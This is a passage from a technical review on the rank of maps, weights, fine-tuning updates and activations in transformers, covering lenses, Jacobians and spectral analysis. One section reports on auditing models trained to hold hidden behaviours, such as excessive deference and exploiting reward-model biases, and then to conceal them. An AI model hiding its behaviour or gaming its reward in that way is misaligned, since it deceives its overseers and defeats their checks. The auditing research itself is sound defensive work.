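*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) describes a residual network as a product of such perturbed identities and links the copied part to high-rank features. It proposes multiplying the copy by a factor that decreases with depth, whereas ordinary transformers use a factor of 1. With a factor of 0.8 at each of 12 layers, for example, 7% of the copy's strength would remain. Ostrow and colleagues note that the Jacobian becomes increasingly similar to the identity towards the output. This alone can give a late-layer Jacobian a high rank.

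The identity can also make a network look more linear than it is. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. The score was about 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, but it fell considerably when they predicted only the change between layers. They attribute the high score partly to the small size of what each block adds. For example, if a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream and unrelated to it, the identity map alone scores 1/1.01, or 0.99. A linear map can thus reach this score without capturing anything the block computes. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites further evidence that deeper layers approach the identity in models that normalise activations before each block.

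For least squares, subtracting I from the fitted map gives the same result as regressing the change, Y − X, on X. The subtraction removes the copy but leaves all the estimation noise. With ridge regression, fitting the change directly is better. The penalty shrinks the fitted identity slightly below 1, so subtracting I afterwards leaves a small remnant in every direction.

A layer may also rescale the whole stream. If it multiplies everything by 0.9, W − I contains −0.1 times the identity and has full rank again. Subtracting cI instead, where c is the average of W's diagonal entries, removes most of the rescaled copy, because cI is the multiple of the identity closest to W.

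### Changes of coordinates

Subtracting the identity makes little sense for a map between two models, because they may store the same information in different coordinates. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on the fact that one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing its output. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the recipe for a rotation Q:

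1. Multiply the embeddings, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by Q.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation.

This works for models that use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, provided one first folds any per-coordinate scaling into the neighbouring weights. A rotation does not change an activation's length, so every reading matrix still produces the same numbers.

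Given enough data, a regression from the original model's activations to the rotated model's would recover the rotation Q. All the singular values of Q are 1, so its stable rank and participation ratio would equal the full width of the stream. The same would be true for any model and its rotated copy, whatever function they computed.

The recipe allows fewer rotations in models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation must preserve the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into the weights. The recipe fails in models that normalise a block's output and scale each coordinate separately before adding the output to the stream.

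The hidden layers of some networks can differ by much more than a rotation. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies two-layer linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. If the first layer multiplies by an invertible matrix A, the second can multiply by A⁻¹, and all such networks have the same expected error. The map between the hidden layers of two of these networks could be any invertible matrix, so its spectrum could be flat or steep even though both networks compute the same function.

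A rotation often accounts for much of the relation between real models' representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tried to match sentences with their translations using the activations of separately trained monolingual models. Comparing the activations directly found the right sentence 0.2% of the time, but rotating one set first raised this to 88.7%.

A high-rank map between two models may be largely a change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, collected the directions that most promote particular words in each model's output and fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's. On words left out of the fit, the rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unconstrained linear map across language models. The rank of a fitted rotation is not measured from the data, because the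 fitting method sets its singular values to 1.

The choice of coordinates can also affect the singular values of a Jacobian within one model. Murphy and Brostow explain that changing the coordinates at a layer by an invertible matrix M, and undoing the change in the next layers, turns the Jacobian J into JM⁻¹. This changes the singular values if M stretches some directions more than others, but not if M is a rotation.

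### Curvature

A linear fit can also spread a simple nonlinear function over many directions. Suppose an early layer represents a single number t, which follows a standard Gaussian distribution across texts. The layer stores t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t in three separate coordinates. The next part of the network uses only the first coordinate, t, and computes the same three values from it as outputs.

The network uses one input direction, but a least-squares fit finds three. The three coordinates are uncorrelated and each output equals the matching coordinate, so the best linear map is the 3 by 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. This map has no error, so it would pass every test on new data. The fit needs the extra coordinates because no linear function of t predicts t² − 1. With 50 such coordinates, the rank would be 50.

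An averaged Jacobian gives a different answer, a rank of 1. A small change in the first coordinate changes the three outputs at rates of 1, 2t and 3t² − 3, which average 1, 0 and 0, while changes in the other two coordinates have no effect. The average Jacobian therefore captures the one input direction that matters but misses two of the three outputs. An intervention would also reveal the regression's mistake, because changing only the second coordinate would leave the outputs unchanged.

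A linear map can describe a computation correctly and still have more directions than the computation has variables. A position on a ring, for example, requires two coordinates, a sine and a cosine. In the ring task of Ostrow and colleagues, the main component of each variable therefore contributes two equal singular values to the averaged Jacobian of an optimal predictor.

The best linear approximation of a nonlinear function also depends on the inputs. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fitted linear maps to blocks of Mistral 7B, a language model. The share of variance they explained ranged from 17% for the first block to 93% for the last. Replacing the last block with a linear map of rank 773 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the share of variance explained fell from 94% to 60%. The paper attributes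 this partly to accumulating errors and partly to later blocks receiving inputs unlike those used to fit the maps. The map's rank therefore depends on both the block and its inputs, and for the first block it describes only a small part of what the block does.

Whipp checks for simple nonlinear structure by holding the best linear map fixed and training a small additional term to predict the map's error. The term contains 16 products, each of two weighted sums of the inputs. If the term predicts much of the error on new data, the block may be computing something simple that a linear map describes badly.

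### Formatting and centring

Any systematic difference between two conditions can add directions to a map or table built from them. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, studied how safety training changes a model's activations by recording them on 200 harmful requests in three base models and their safety-trained versions, then subtracting one set from the other. Researchers normally give the trained version prompts in a chat format, which marks each speaker's turn, and give the base model plain text, so the difference combines the effects of training and formatting.

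The table gives the number of components needed for 95% of the squared size, averaged over layers.

| Activation difference | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model in chat format minus base model on plain text | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Both models in chat format | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Trained model in chat format minus the same model on plain text | 54 | 60 | 40 |
| Both in chat format, average difference subtracted | 78 | 76 | 80 |

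Mismatched formatting inflated the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. Changing only the formatting within a single model produced a higher effective rank than safety training did. Adding more prompts would not remove this effect, because every prompt has the formatting difference.

Subtracting the average difference raised the number of components needed to reach 95% of the total squared size from 12–17 to 76–80. The average is a shift that all the prompts share, and it accounts for most of the squared size. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, one component holds at least 80% of the total. If the shared shift holds exactly 80%, the other components need to cover only three-quarters of the remainder before the average is subtracted, but 95% of it afterwards. The lower count describes how concentrated the whole change is, while the higher one describes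 how the change varies from prompt to prompt.

The higher count, 76–80, is also less certain. Small samples usually make the effective rank of centred activations too low, so it might rise with more prompts. Nakamura repeated the measurement with 50, 100 and 200 prompts at one middle layer of two models, but only for the uncentred differences, which the shared shift dominates. That count went from 9 to 16 to 17 for Llama and from 12 to 22 to 24 for Gemma, so it seemed to be levelling off.

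Even the uncentred count may be too low in some layers. Resampling the 200 prompts with replacement leaves about 126 distinct ones, which lowered the average count at a late Qwen layer from 49 to 36.

Nakamura also tried subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts. This brought the top singular direction closer to the known refusal direction, raising the cosine from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. It also raised the effective rank to between 41 and 59, so the version that best identified the direction did not have the lowest rank. More generally, directions with larger singular values did not reliably have larger effects on behaviour.

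### Directions that the data leave free

Data constrain a fitted map only along the input directions they cover, and the fitting method determines the rest. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) rotates a language model's activations on claims in other languages towards its activations on the same claims in English. Each rotation is fitted to 750 claims, in models with at least 3,072 activation coordinates. Once the averages are subtracted, the activations span at most 749 directions, so the data leave the rotation undetermined along at least three-quarters of the input dimensions.

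A rotation always has full rank, whereas minimum-norm least squares on the same pairs would give a rank of at most 749. The directions these pairs leave undetermined carry at most 1.7% of an activation on a new claim. When Ahmad and colleagues switched to the rotation closest to the identity among those that fit equally well, their measure of how well the model separates true from false claims changed by less than 0.001.

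Free directions can even pass a split-half test. If two lenses start from the identity matrix and train on separate halves of the data, they will agree perfectly along every direction that neither half covers, unless the researcher subtracts the starting matrix before comparing them.

The output side of a map can have free directions too. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that a lens's output can contain any error that doesn't change the result of the model's final readout. If the readout begins with LayerNorm, for instance, adding the same amount to every coordinate of the lens's output has no effect on the prediction. A regression onto activations, however, penalises errors in every output direction, including those that have no effect on later layers.

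*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about steering. To first order, adding a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order, and no test of behaviour can distinguish them at that order. Similarly, when a map's output enters the later layers, adding v₀aᵀ to the map, for any vector a, can raise its rank by one without changing the scores to first order.

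Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence that such directions are common. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality, and classifiers of the generated text detected little difference on average. But adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so the later layers did not ignore these vectors. They also estimated the number of ignored directions from activations on 200 prompts, which span at most 200 directions, instead of from the Jacobian.

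Whitening a map removes its arbitrary behavior in input directions the data doesn't cover, because it multiplies those directions by zero. On the output side, a researcher can multiply the map by the Jacobian from its output layer to the model's final scores. Output directions with little effect on the model's predictions then contribute little to the measured rank.

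## What ranks do transformer weights and activations have?

A transformer's design sets firm upper limits on the rank of some maps, and a researcher can work out these limits before fitting. Measured ranks of weights, weight updates and activations are a weaker guide, because they depend on the training settings and on how rank is counted.

### Limits from architecture

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its value matrix compresses the residual stream at an earlier token into a short vector, and its output matrix expands that vector back to full width. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations and 32 heads, the short vector has 4,096/32 = 128 numbers. The product of the two matrices maps the earlier token's stream to the head's output, and its rank can't exceed 128 because the map passes through this vector.

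This limit also applies to noisy estimates. Suppose a researcher uses least squares to fit a map from the residual stream to one head's output. All the outputs lie in the 128 dimensions that the head's output matrix can reach. The fitted map, (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, is the table of outputs Y multiplied by other matrices, so its rank can't exceed the rank of Y. With enough data, the fit would have rank 128 whether the true relation used three directions or all 128.

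Together, the 32 heads can reach a rank of 32 × 128 = 4,096, which is full rank. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix. LLaMA-3-8B has the same width and number of heads as LLaMA-2-7B but only 8 value heads, so an attention layer takes at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers from each token. The sum of its heads' maps therefore has rank at most 1,024. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the limit is 128 in an 896-dimensional residual stream.

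Feed-forward blocks usually expand the residual stream, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result, so their design allows full rank. The residual connection adds an identity matrix, which already has full rank. The architecture therefore puts no useful limit on the rank of a map across one or more whole blocks. Even where the architecture does limit rank, the limit doesn't show how evenly the map uses the available directions.

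### Outliers and bulk in trained weights

A weight matrix has no estimation error, because a researcher can read every entry exactly. Its "noise" is what remains of its random initial values, plus chance effects of training, such as data order. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) describes a trained matrix as a random starting matrix plus a series of rank-one gradient steps. If the steps reinforce one another in a few directions, those directions produce singular values that stand out above the bulk of values due to noise.

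Removing this kind of noise can reduce a network's accuracy, because later layers learn to use the random part's output. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) demonstrated this with small image classifiers in *Small Singular Values Matter*. In one network, they froze the first two layers at their random starting values, so that these layers contained only noise, and trained the rest. The network reached 46% accuracy on ten classes of photographs. They then zeroed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the two frozen layers, and accuracy fell to chance. The same treatment reduced a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

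*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) measured how many singular values of attention weight matrices stand out from noise in 11 pretrained models. It estimated each matrix's noise variance from the median squared singular value, used that to calculate a bulk edge (the largest singular value expected from noise alone), and counted the values above it as outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, had an average of 1,519 outliers per layer. These outliers accounted for 88% of the sum of squared singular values.

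These counts need a noise baseline. The study divides the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. With the usual edge formula, this puts the cut for a square matrix at twice the median. In pure noise, the true edge is about 6.1 times the median, so the cut falls well inside the bulk. The last two columns show what this cut would produce on random matrices of the same shape.

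| Matrix | Outliers per layer | Share of squared size | Outliers in pure noise | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 1,519 | 88% | about 1,290 | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 1,392 | 79% | about 1,290 | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 219 | 43% | about 140 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 13 | 16% | about 11 | 15% |

Most of the counted outliers are therefore no larger than noise could produce, although every matrix except Qwen's clearly differs from noise in its share of squared size. Relative to noise, the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, have more concentrated structure than those of LLaMA-2-7B, which does not. Dewage and colleagues conclude from the low counts that value matrices are less structured under grouped-query attention. But those matrices are also narrower, and the count for pure noise falls even faster than the observed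 count.

Dewage and colleagues also tested what each part of the spectrum does. Zeroing all the outliers in Mistral-7B's attention matrices reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for passages, from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Zeroing the outliers removed most of the squared size of three of the four matrices in each layer, so it was likely to cause severe damage whatever the outliers represented.

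Removing directions below the cut gives better evidence about the bulk. In LLaMA-2-7B, the team zeroed a random set of these directions, as many as there were outliers. HellaSwag accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 33%. Since chance is 25%, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. In LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing about a fifth of the directions in the value matrices, all from below the cut, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to 25%. The team made only one random selection in each case, but such large losses are hard to explain if the bulk contains only disposable noise.

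An outlier need not be useful either. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained to imitate a known function. It finds that training can produce outliers in directions that carry no information about that function, even though the data vary equally in all those directions. These outliers still stand above an ordinary-looking noise bulk.

Weight matrices in the same model can differ in how well the noise curve fits their singular values. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) show two matrices from the same image transformer. The curve fits one almost perfectly, with 99.7% of the singular values in the bulk, and the other badly, with 73% in the bulk. Berlyand and colleagues use the quality of the fit to decide how heavily to prune each layer, and do not claim that every direction below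 the edge of the bulk is noise.

### Why small singular values can matter

Staats and colleagues tested whether the smallest singular values are the safest to discard in Pythia-410m, a small language model. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

Removing the largest tenth did the most damage in every type of matrix. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups. The size of the deletion can't explain this, because the smallest tenth accounts for the least squared size.

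The shape of the matrices helps to explain this. Feed-forward matrices are typically four times as long as they are wide, and a random matrix of that shape has no singular values near zero. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix of unit-variance noise, the singular values range from about 28 to 83. A singular value of 10 is therefore an outlier below this range, and shows that training has weakened the network's response along that direction. In a square matrix, the singular values of noise extend down to zero, so an unusually small value can't stand out.

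The directions of these low outliers also match directions in the data. Staats and colleagues compared the input singular directions of a feed-forward matrix in BERT, an older language model, with the principal directions of the layer's activations. The best matches had cosines above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and considerably lower cosines in the bulk. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.12.

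In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds, but when they removed them after fine-tuning, it fell sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. This could reconcile two earlier results, because the researchers who found small values essential had fine-tuned their models before removing them, and those who found that removing them could help had not.

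However, a model that loses directions before fine-tuning can learn to compensate, while a model that loses them afterwards cannot. Briefly training the model further after the late removal would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, deleting the smallest singular values from a finished model is not a safe way to remove noise. The earlier tests of spectral cuts on small image classifiers also found useful information in the bulk.

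### The heavy-tailed account

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a different description of trained weights. In their theory, good training produces correlations of many sizes, so the spectrum has a long tail instead of a bulk and a few separate outliers. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, develop it further. If λ is an eigenvalue (a squared singular value, up to scaling), its density in the tail follows a power law:

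ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Martin and Hinrichs associate α = 2 with ideal learning and suggest that overfitting begins below that value. They report that researchers have used such exponents to predict trends in the accuracy of large pretrained models without access to any data. They checked the new theory's assumptions directly on a three-layer network, so the evidence for large transformers is mainly the correlation between these exponents and model quality.

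A power-law spectrum has no natural cutoff. An exponent of 2 means that the kth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k. If this held for the whole spectrum of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the matrix's effective rank would be about 9 if measured by stable rank, 48 by participation ratio, and 1,700 by the number of directions needed for 90% of the squared Frobenius norm.

The two accounts agree on part of the spectrum. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) cites tests by Thamm and colleagues, who found that singular vectors in the bulk look much like random ones. The vectors that differ belong mainly to large singular values. The accounts disagree mostly about the region in between, where a heavy tail fades into the bulk and any sharp division is the researcher's choice.

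Prakash and Martin also use an empirical baseline that suits weight matrices. They shuffle all the entries of a matrix, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and compare the resulting spectrum with the noise curve. Outliers that remain after shuffling can come from a few very large entries. In a network trained for up to ten million steps on 1,000 handwritten digits, one layer had no such outliers when test accuracy peaked, but nine after accuracy had collapsed. An outlier count for the original matrix should therefore use both the shuffled matrix and the theoretical edge as baselines, because very large entries can affect the original spectrum too.

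### Rank and performance in 108 models

If rank measures how much a model has learned, it should predict performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does for the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and measured the matrix's entropy effective rank as a percentage of its maximum.

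The best models often had a high effective rank, but the relation was loose. Among models of the same size and similar prediction error, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% at 28 million parameters and from about 10% to 80% at 4 million, the smallest size. Effective rank also didn't reliably predict how well the models learned from fine-tuning.

Training settings had a clearer effect on the effective rank. Larger batches consistently raised it, and weaker weight decay lowered it substantially, but neither change consistently improved performance. Many poor models with a high effective rank had trained on few tokens in large batches, and so had taken few training steps. Their effective rank was probably high because an unembedding matrix starts with an almost flat spectrum. In a random matrix with 50,000 rows and 500 columns, all singular values lie within about 10% of their average,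 and the entropy effective rank is over 99% of the maximum. A high effective rank can therefore mean that training has barely changed the matrix.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined a claim that low rank harms small models. Pythia-14M gets worse near the end of training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding drops. The team trained a model that differed only in how it arranged attention, and neither its performance nor its rank collapsed. Another version, trained on fewer tokens in smaller batches, had a much lower rank but did not get worse, so low rank is not enough to cause the decline. However, the models with the lowest ranks lost much more accuracy when the team stored their weights at lower precision.

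The rank of the final-layer activations changed little between training settings and correlated only weakly with the rank of the unembedding, so a researcher can't infer one from the other. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings.

### The low-rank hypothesis about weight updates

The belief that fine-tuning makes low-rank changes comes largely from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an update BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA trained 37.7 million parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and performed about as well as full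 fine-tuning on several tasks.

LoRA's success shows that a low-rank update can be sufficient, but not that unrestricted fine-tuning would produce one. Altaf cites measurements by Biderman and colleagues in which full fine-tuning updates needed 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to hold 90% of their squared norm. *Behemoth* (2026) concludes that the rank of a full update is also a poor guide to the rank LoRA needs. It fine-tuned a small model of width 256 to change a single fact, and 95% of the resulting update fitted into fewer than 40 directions. Yet at rank 32, LoRA generally had to modify several blocks to make the change fully, while at rank 64 or more it did not need to.

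Unrestricted training should produce weight matrices with full strict rank. The gradient of a weight matrix for one token is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one. The gradient for a batch adds up these products over several thousand tokens, and they normally point in different directions. A single training step can therefore give a 4,096-dimensional matrix a full-rank update, even if almost all the useful change lies along one direction.

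### Rounding and the rank of updates

Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning updates have nearly full rank, also found that the updates left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. The identity matrix, for example, has full rank with only one non-zero entry per row. If 5% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, each row has about 200 changes on average, which is normally more than enough for full rank.

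Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and that the low learning rates typical of reinforcement learning keep most changes below that size. In one run that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined, all but 0.54% of the weights changed in the more precise 32-bit copy used for training, but conversion to bfloat16 erased most of those changes.

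Rounding can turn a rank-one update into a full-rank one. Suppose training raises every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by the same small amount δ, which is a rank-one change, and rounding keeps a random fifth of these increases and erases the rest. The stored update then has one singular value of about 819δ, while the others reach only about 51δ. The large singular value accounts for only 20% of the update's squared Frobenius norm, and the other 80% is a rounding effect spread over the remaining 4,095 directions. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows that a published update can have full rank for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

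Rounding also complicates a test of whether the weak part is reproducible. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Similar training signals may partly explain this overlap. But both runs also started from the same weights, and a change of a given size is more likely to survive rounding if the weight is small. Some of the overlap would therefore occur even if the changes had nothing in common.

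### How one direction can keep most of the gain

The near-full ranks are largely compatible with the finding of Cai and colleagues that the strongest direction of each update preserved almost all of the reasoning accuracy, because they rescaled that direction. In their updates from DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, the strongest direction had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or about 3.7% of its squared norm, so they multiplied it by about five to match the full update's norm. When they varied the multiplier, performance peaked at about 70% of that strength, which is still more than three times the direction's original strength.

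A share of 3.7% is small, but the strongest direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix holds only about 0.1% of the squared size. Altaf similarly found that updates have nearly full rank but are far more concentrated than noise at the top of the spectrum. An update can thus have one unusually strong direction and thousands of weak ones that together hold most of its squared size.

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of training. The last two columns give accuracy on a mathematics test as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

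| Training method | Average norm of update | Strongest direction only | 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.79 | 62% | 93% |
| Distillation on the model's own outputs | 1.46 | 56% | 89% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 2.5% | 47% |
| Distillation on fixed data | 21.24 | 1.5% | 23% |

They interpret this as a special property of reinforcement learning. But the supervised fine-tuning started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored about 62% on the same test after only 5% of a reinforcement learning run. A model that keeps 2.5% of the trained accuracy is almost certainly much worse than it was before fine-tuning. Concentrating such a large update in one direction probably damaged the model, so the result doesn't show how many directions the fine-tuning needed. The reinforcement learning update was about a thousand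 times smaller, so it was much safer to rescale.

The weak directions may also support abilities that mathematics tests don't measure. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, reduced the updates of several reasoning models to their strongest direction, again with rescaling. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores fell from 53% to 47% on instruction following, from 87% to 83% on general knowledge, and from 87% to 82% on safety. They conclude that the discarded directions preserve these abilities, but the rescaling also made the strongest direction several times stronger, which could have caused the losses by itself. Removing the weak directions without rescaling would distinguish these explanations.

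The singular values of the weak part fall in a smooth, nearly straight line. Pure noise in a square matrix produces much the same line, so this is not evidence of structure, though Ye and colleagues also argue that it shows the weak part can't be random. They trained a rank-one LoRA update on the same task and found that its cosine with the strongest direction of the full update was near zero. The output directions of the two matrices were more similar than their input directions. If such a LoRA update works as well as full training, as earlier work suggests, a rank-one change is sufficient but not unique.

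### Auditing models through their weight updates

Auditors have used the strongest direction of each weight update to look for hidden behaviour. AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, each trained with LoRA, first to have one of 14 unusual behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and then not to admit it. In one model examined in detail, most of the updates had stable ranks between 1 and 2. In a 2026 experiment, auditors reduced every update to rank one, asked the resulting model about its quirks, and gave the answers to another AI system, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

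The guesses included the right answer 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time for models that had learned it from example conversations. The strongest direction may encode the behaviour while weaker ones encode the effect of the training to conceal it, but nobody has tested this directly. The models trained on documents were also much more likely to describe their behaviour before the concealment training, which could explain much of the difference.

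Rank one was too low for a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a system that scores its answers. The auditors identified none of them at rank one, and three at both rank two and rank three. The model's updates also had higher stable ranks. The right number of directions to keep therefore seems to depend on what the model learned. In all these cases, LoRA had already limited the possible rank.

### Activations

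The activations a map operates on also limit the rank it can show. Staats and colleagues cite Yu and Wu, who found that transformer activations are often low-rank although the weights are not. "Low-rank" here means that a few directions hold most of the variance, though a long tail of weak directions can remain, as in the single-layer language model described earlier.

A few activation coordinates may also be far larger than the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues note earlier findings that such "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of how evenly activations are spread. There is a related pattern in the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, where Dewage and colleagues found one coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large query weights in all 32 layers, and another with unusually large output weights in all 32.

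A large output coordinate can make a map look low-rank. Suppose a map predicts 1,000 independent outputs equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the others 1. Even with whitened inputs, the map's squared singular value for the large output is 10,000 times each of the others, so the stable rank is 1.1 and the participation ratio is 1.2. Dividing each output by its standard deviation raises both to 1,000.

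A long tail in the inputs hides directions differently, by raising the detection limit where the input variance is low. In the common example with 10,000 pairs, suppose the variance of the kth input direction is 1/k and the true map has a singular value of 1 along all 1,000 input directions. The detection limit was 0.316 for inputs with unit variance. Dividing by the standard deviation of the kth direction gives 0.316√k, which is below 1 only for the first ten directions. The fit would therefore have about ten singular values above the noise, much like the concentrated map, even though the true map has full rank.

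With 100,000 pairs, about 100 directions would be detectable, and detecting all 1,000 would take about a million pairs. The number of detectable directions would rise in proportion to the data, even though the network and the true map stayed the same.

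## What has been found about the rank of maps used in interpretability?

Researchers seldom publish a noise baseline for a map's rank, but they have run other relevant tests, such as retraining a map at a lower rank or refitting it to fewer prompts. Some maps involve no sampling, so estimation noise can't explain their rank.

### Trained lenses

A lens trained without a rank limit learns a full-rank correction even when a low-rank one would predict almost as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each lens is the identity matrix plus a learned correction. They left the correction's rank unlimited in some runs and capped it at values from 1 to 384 in others. They scored each lens by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its prediction and the model's final prediction, which is zero if the two are identical.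 The table shows results for held-out text.

| Rank limit | Final layer | Average of all layers | First four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 1.037 | 1.747 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.878 | 1.484 |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.755 | 1.256 |
| 64 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| 128 | 0.040 | 0.574 | 0.983 |
| 384 | 0.036 | 0.539 | 0.926 |
| None | 0.041 | 0.543 | – |

The best rank-64 approximation of the unrestricted correction captures 59% of its squared size. Truncating the trained lens to rank 64 raises its final-layer divergence by 54%, to about 0.063, which is worse than the divergence of a lens trained at rank 4. The strongest 64 directions of the unrestricted lens are therefore far from the best 64 for predicting the model's output.

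Noise could account for part of the remaining 41%. In a 768 by 768 matrix of pure noise, the strongest 64 directions would hold about 27% of the squared size, so the correction is clearly more concentrated than noise. But if a few strong directions held 45% of the correction's squared size and noise made up the other 55%, the strongest 64 directions would also hold about 59%.

Limited data probably contributed little of this noise, because training used about 262 million tokens. The optimiser could have contributed more. Pettyjohn and colleagues used a version of Adam, which changes each matrix entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. If an entry's gradients were pure noise, the study's 1,000 steps would typically leave it about 0.02 from its starting value. Over all 590,000 entries, the squares of these changes would sum to about 220, compared with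 a sum of squares of 768 for the identity matrix.

Training with Adam also makes the correction's near-full numerical rank unsurprising. Adam's first step moves nearly every entry up or down by the same amount, and the resulting update matrix usually has a high rank even if a few directions dominate the gradient.

A likely cause of the 54% increase is that the study truncated the lens without whitening it first, which deleted directions that the lens stretches only weakly but that carry a lot of information. Truncating after whitening would test this explanation. Drift can also accumulate freely in directions that activations hardly use or that the model's readout ignores, but it can't explain the increase because deleting it would do no harm.

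The study included one control for truncation. Projecting the lens onto 64 random dimensions raised the divergence more than tenfold. But such a projection keeps only about 8% of a matrix's squared size, compared with 59% for the strongest directions of the correction. The control shows that the strongest directions are better than random ones, but not how much of the rest is noise.

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained the unrestricted lens with three random seeds and found final-layer divergences from 0.039 to 0.049, a wider range than the gap between the unrestricted and rank-64 lenses. A better test, which would need little extra work, would be to subtract the identity from each of the three matrices and take inner products between the resulting corrections. This would show how much of the correction recurs across runs.

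### The Jacobian lens at different depths

The effective rank of a Jacobian lens depends strongly on the layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying the averaged Jacobian by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The study counted the dimensions needed to explain a set percentage of these vectors' variance, then divided that count by the width of the residual stream.

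This fraction is small in the first third of the model, then rises sharply as the vectors spread out to span most of the residual stream. It rises again in the last few layers, which the study attributes to the Jacobian approaching the identity, so this second rise reflects copying more than computation.

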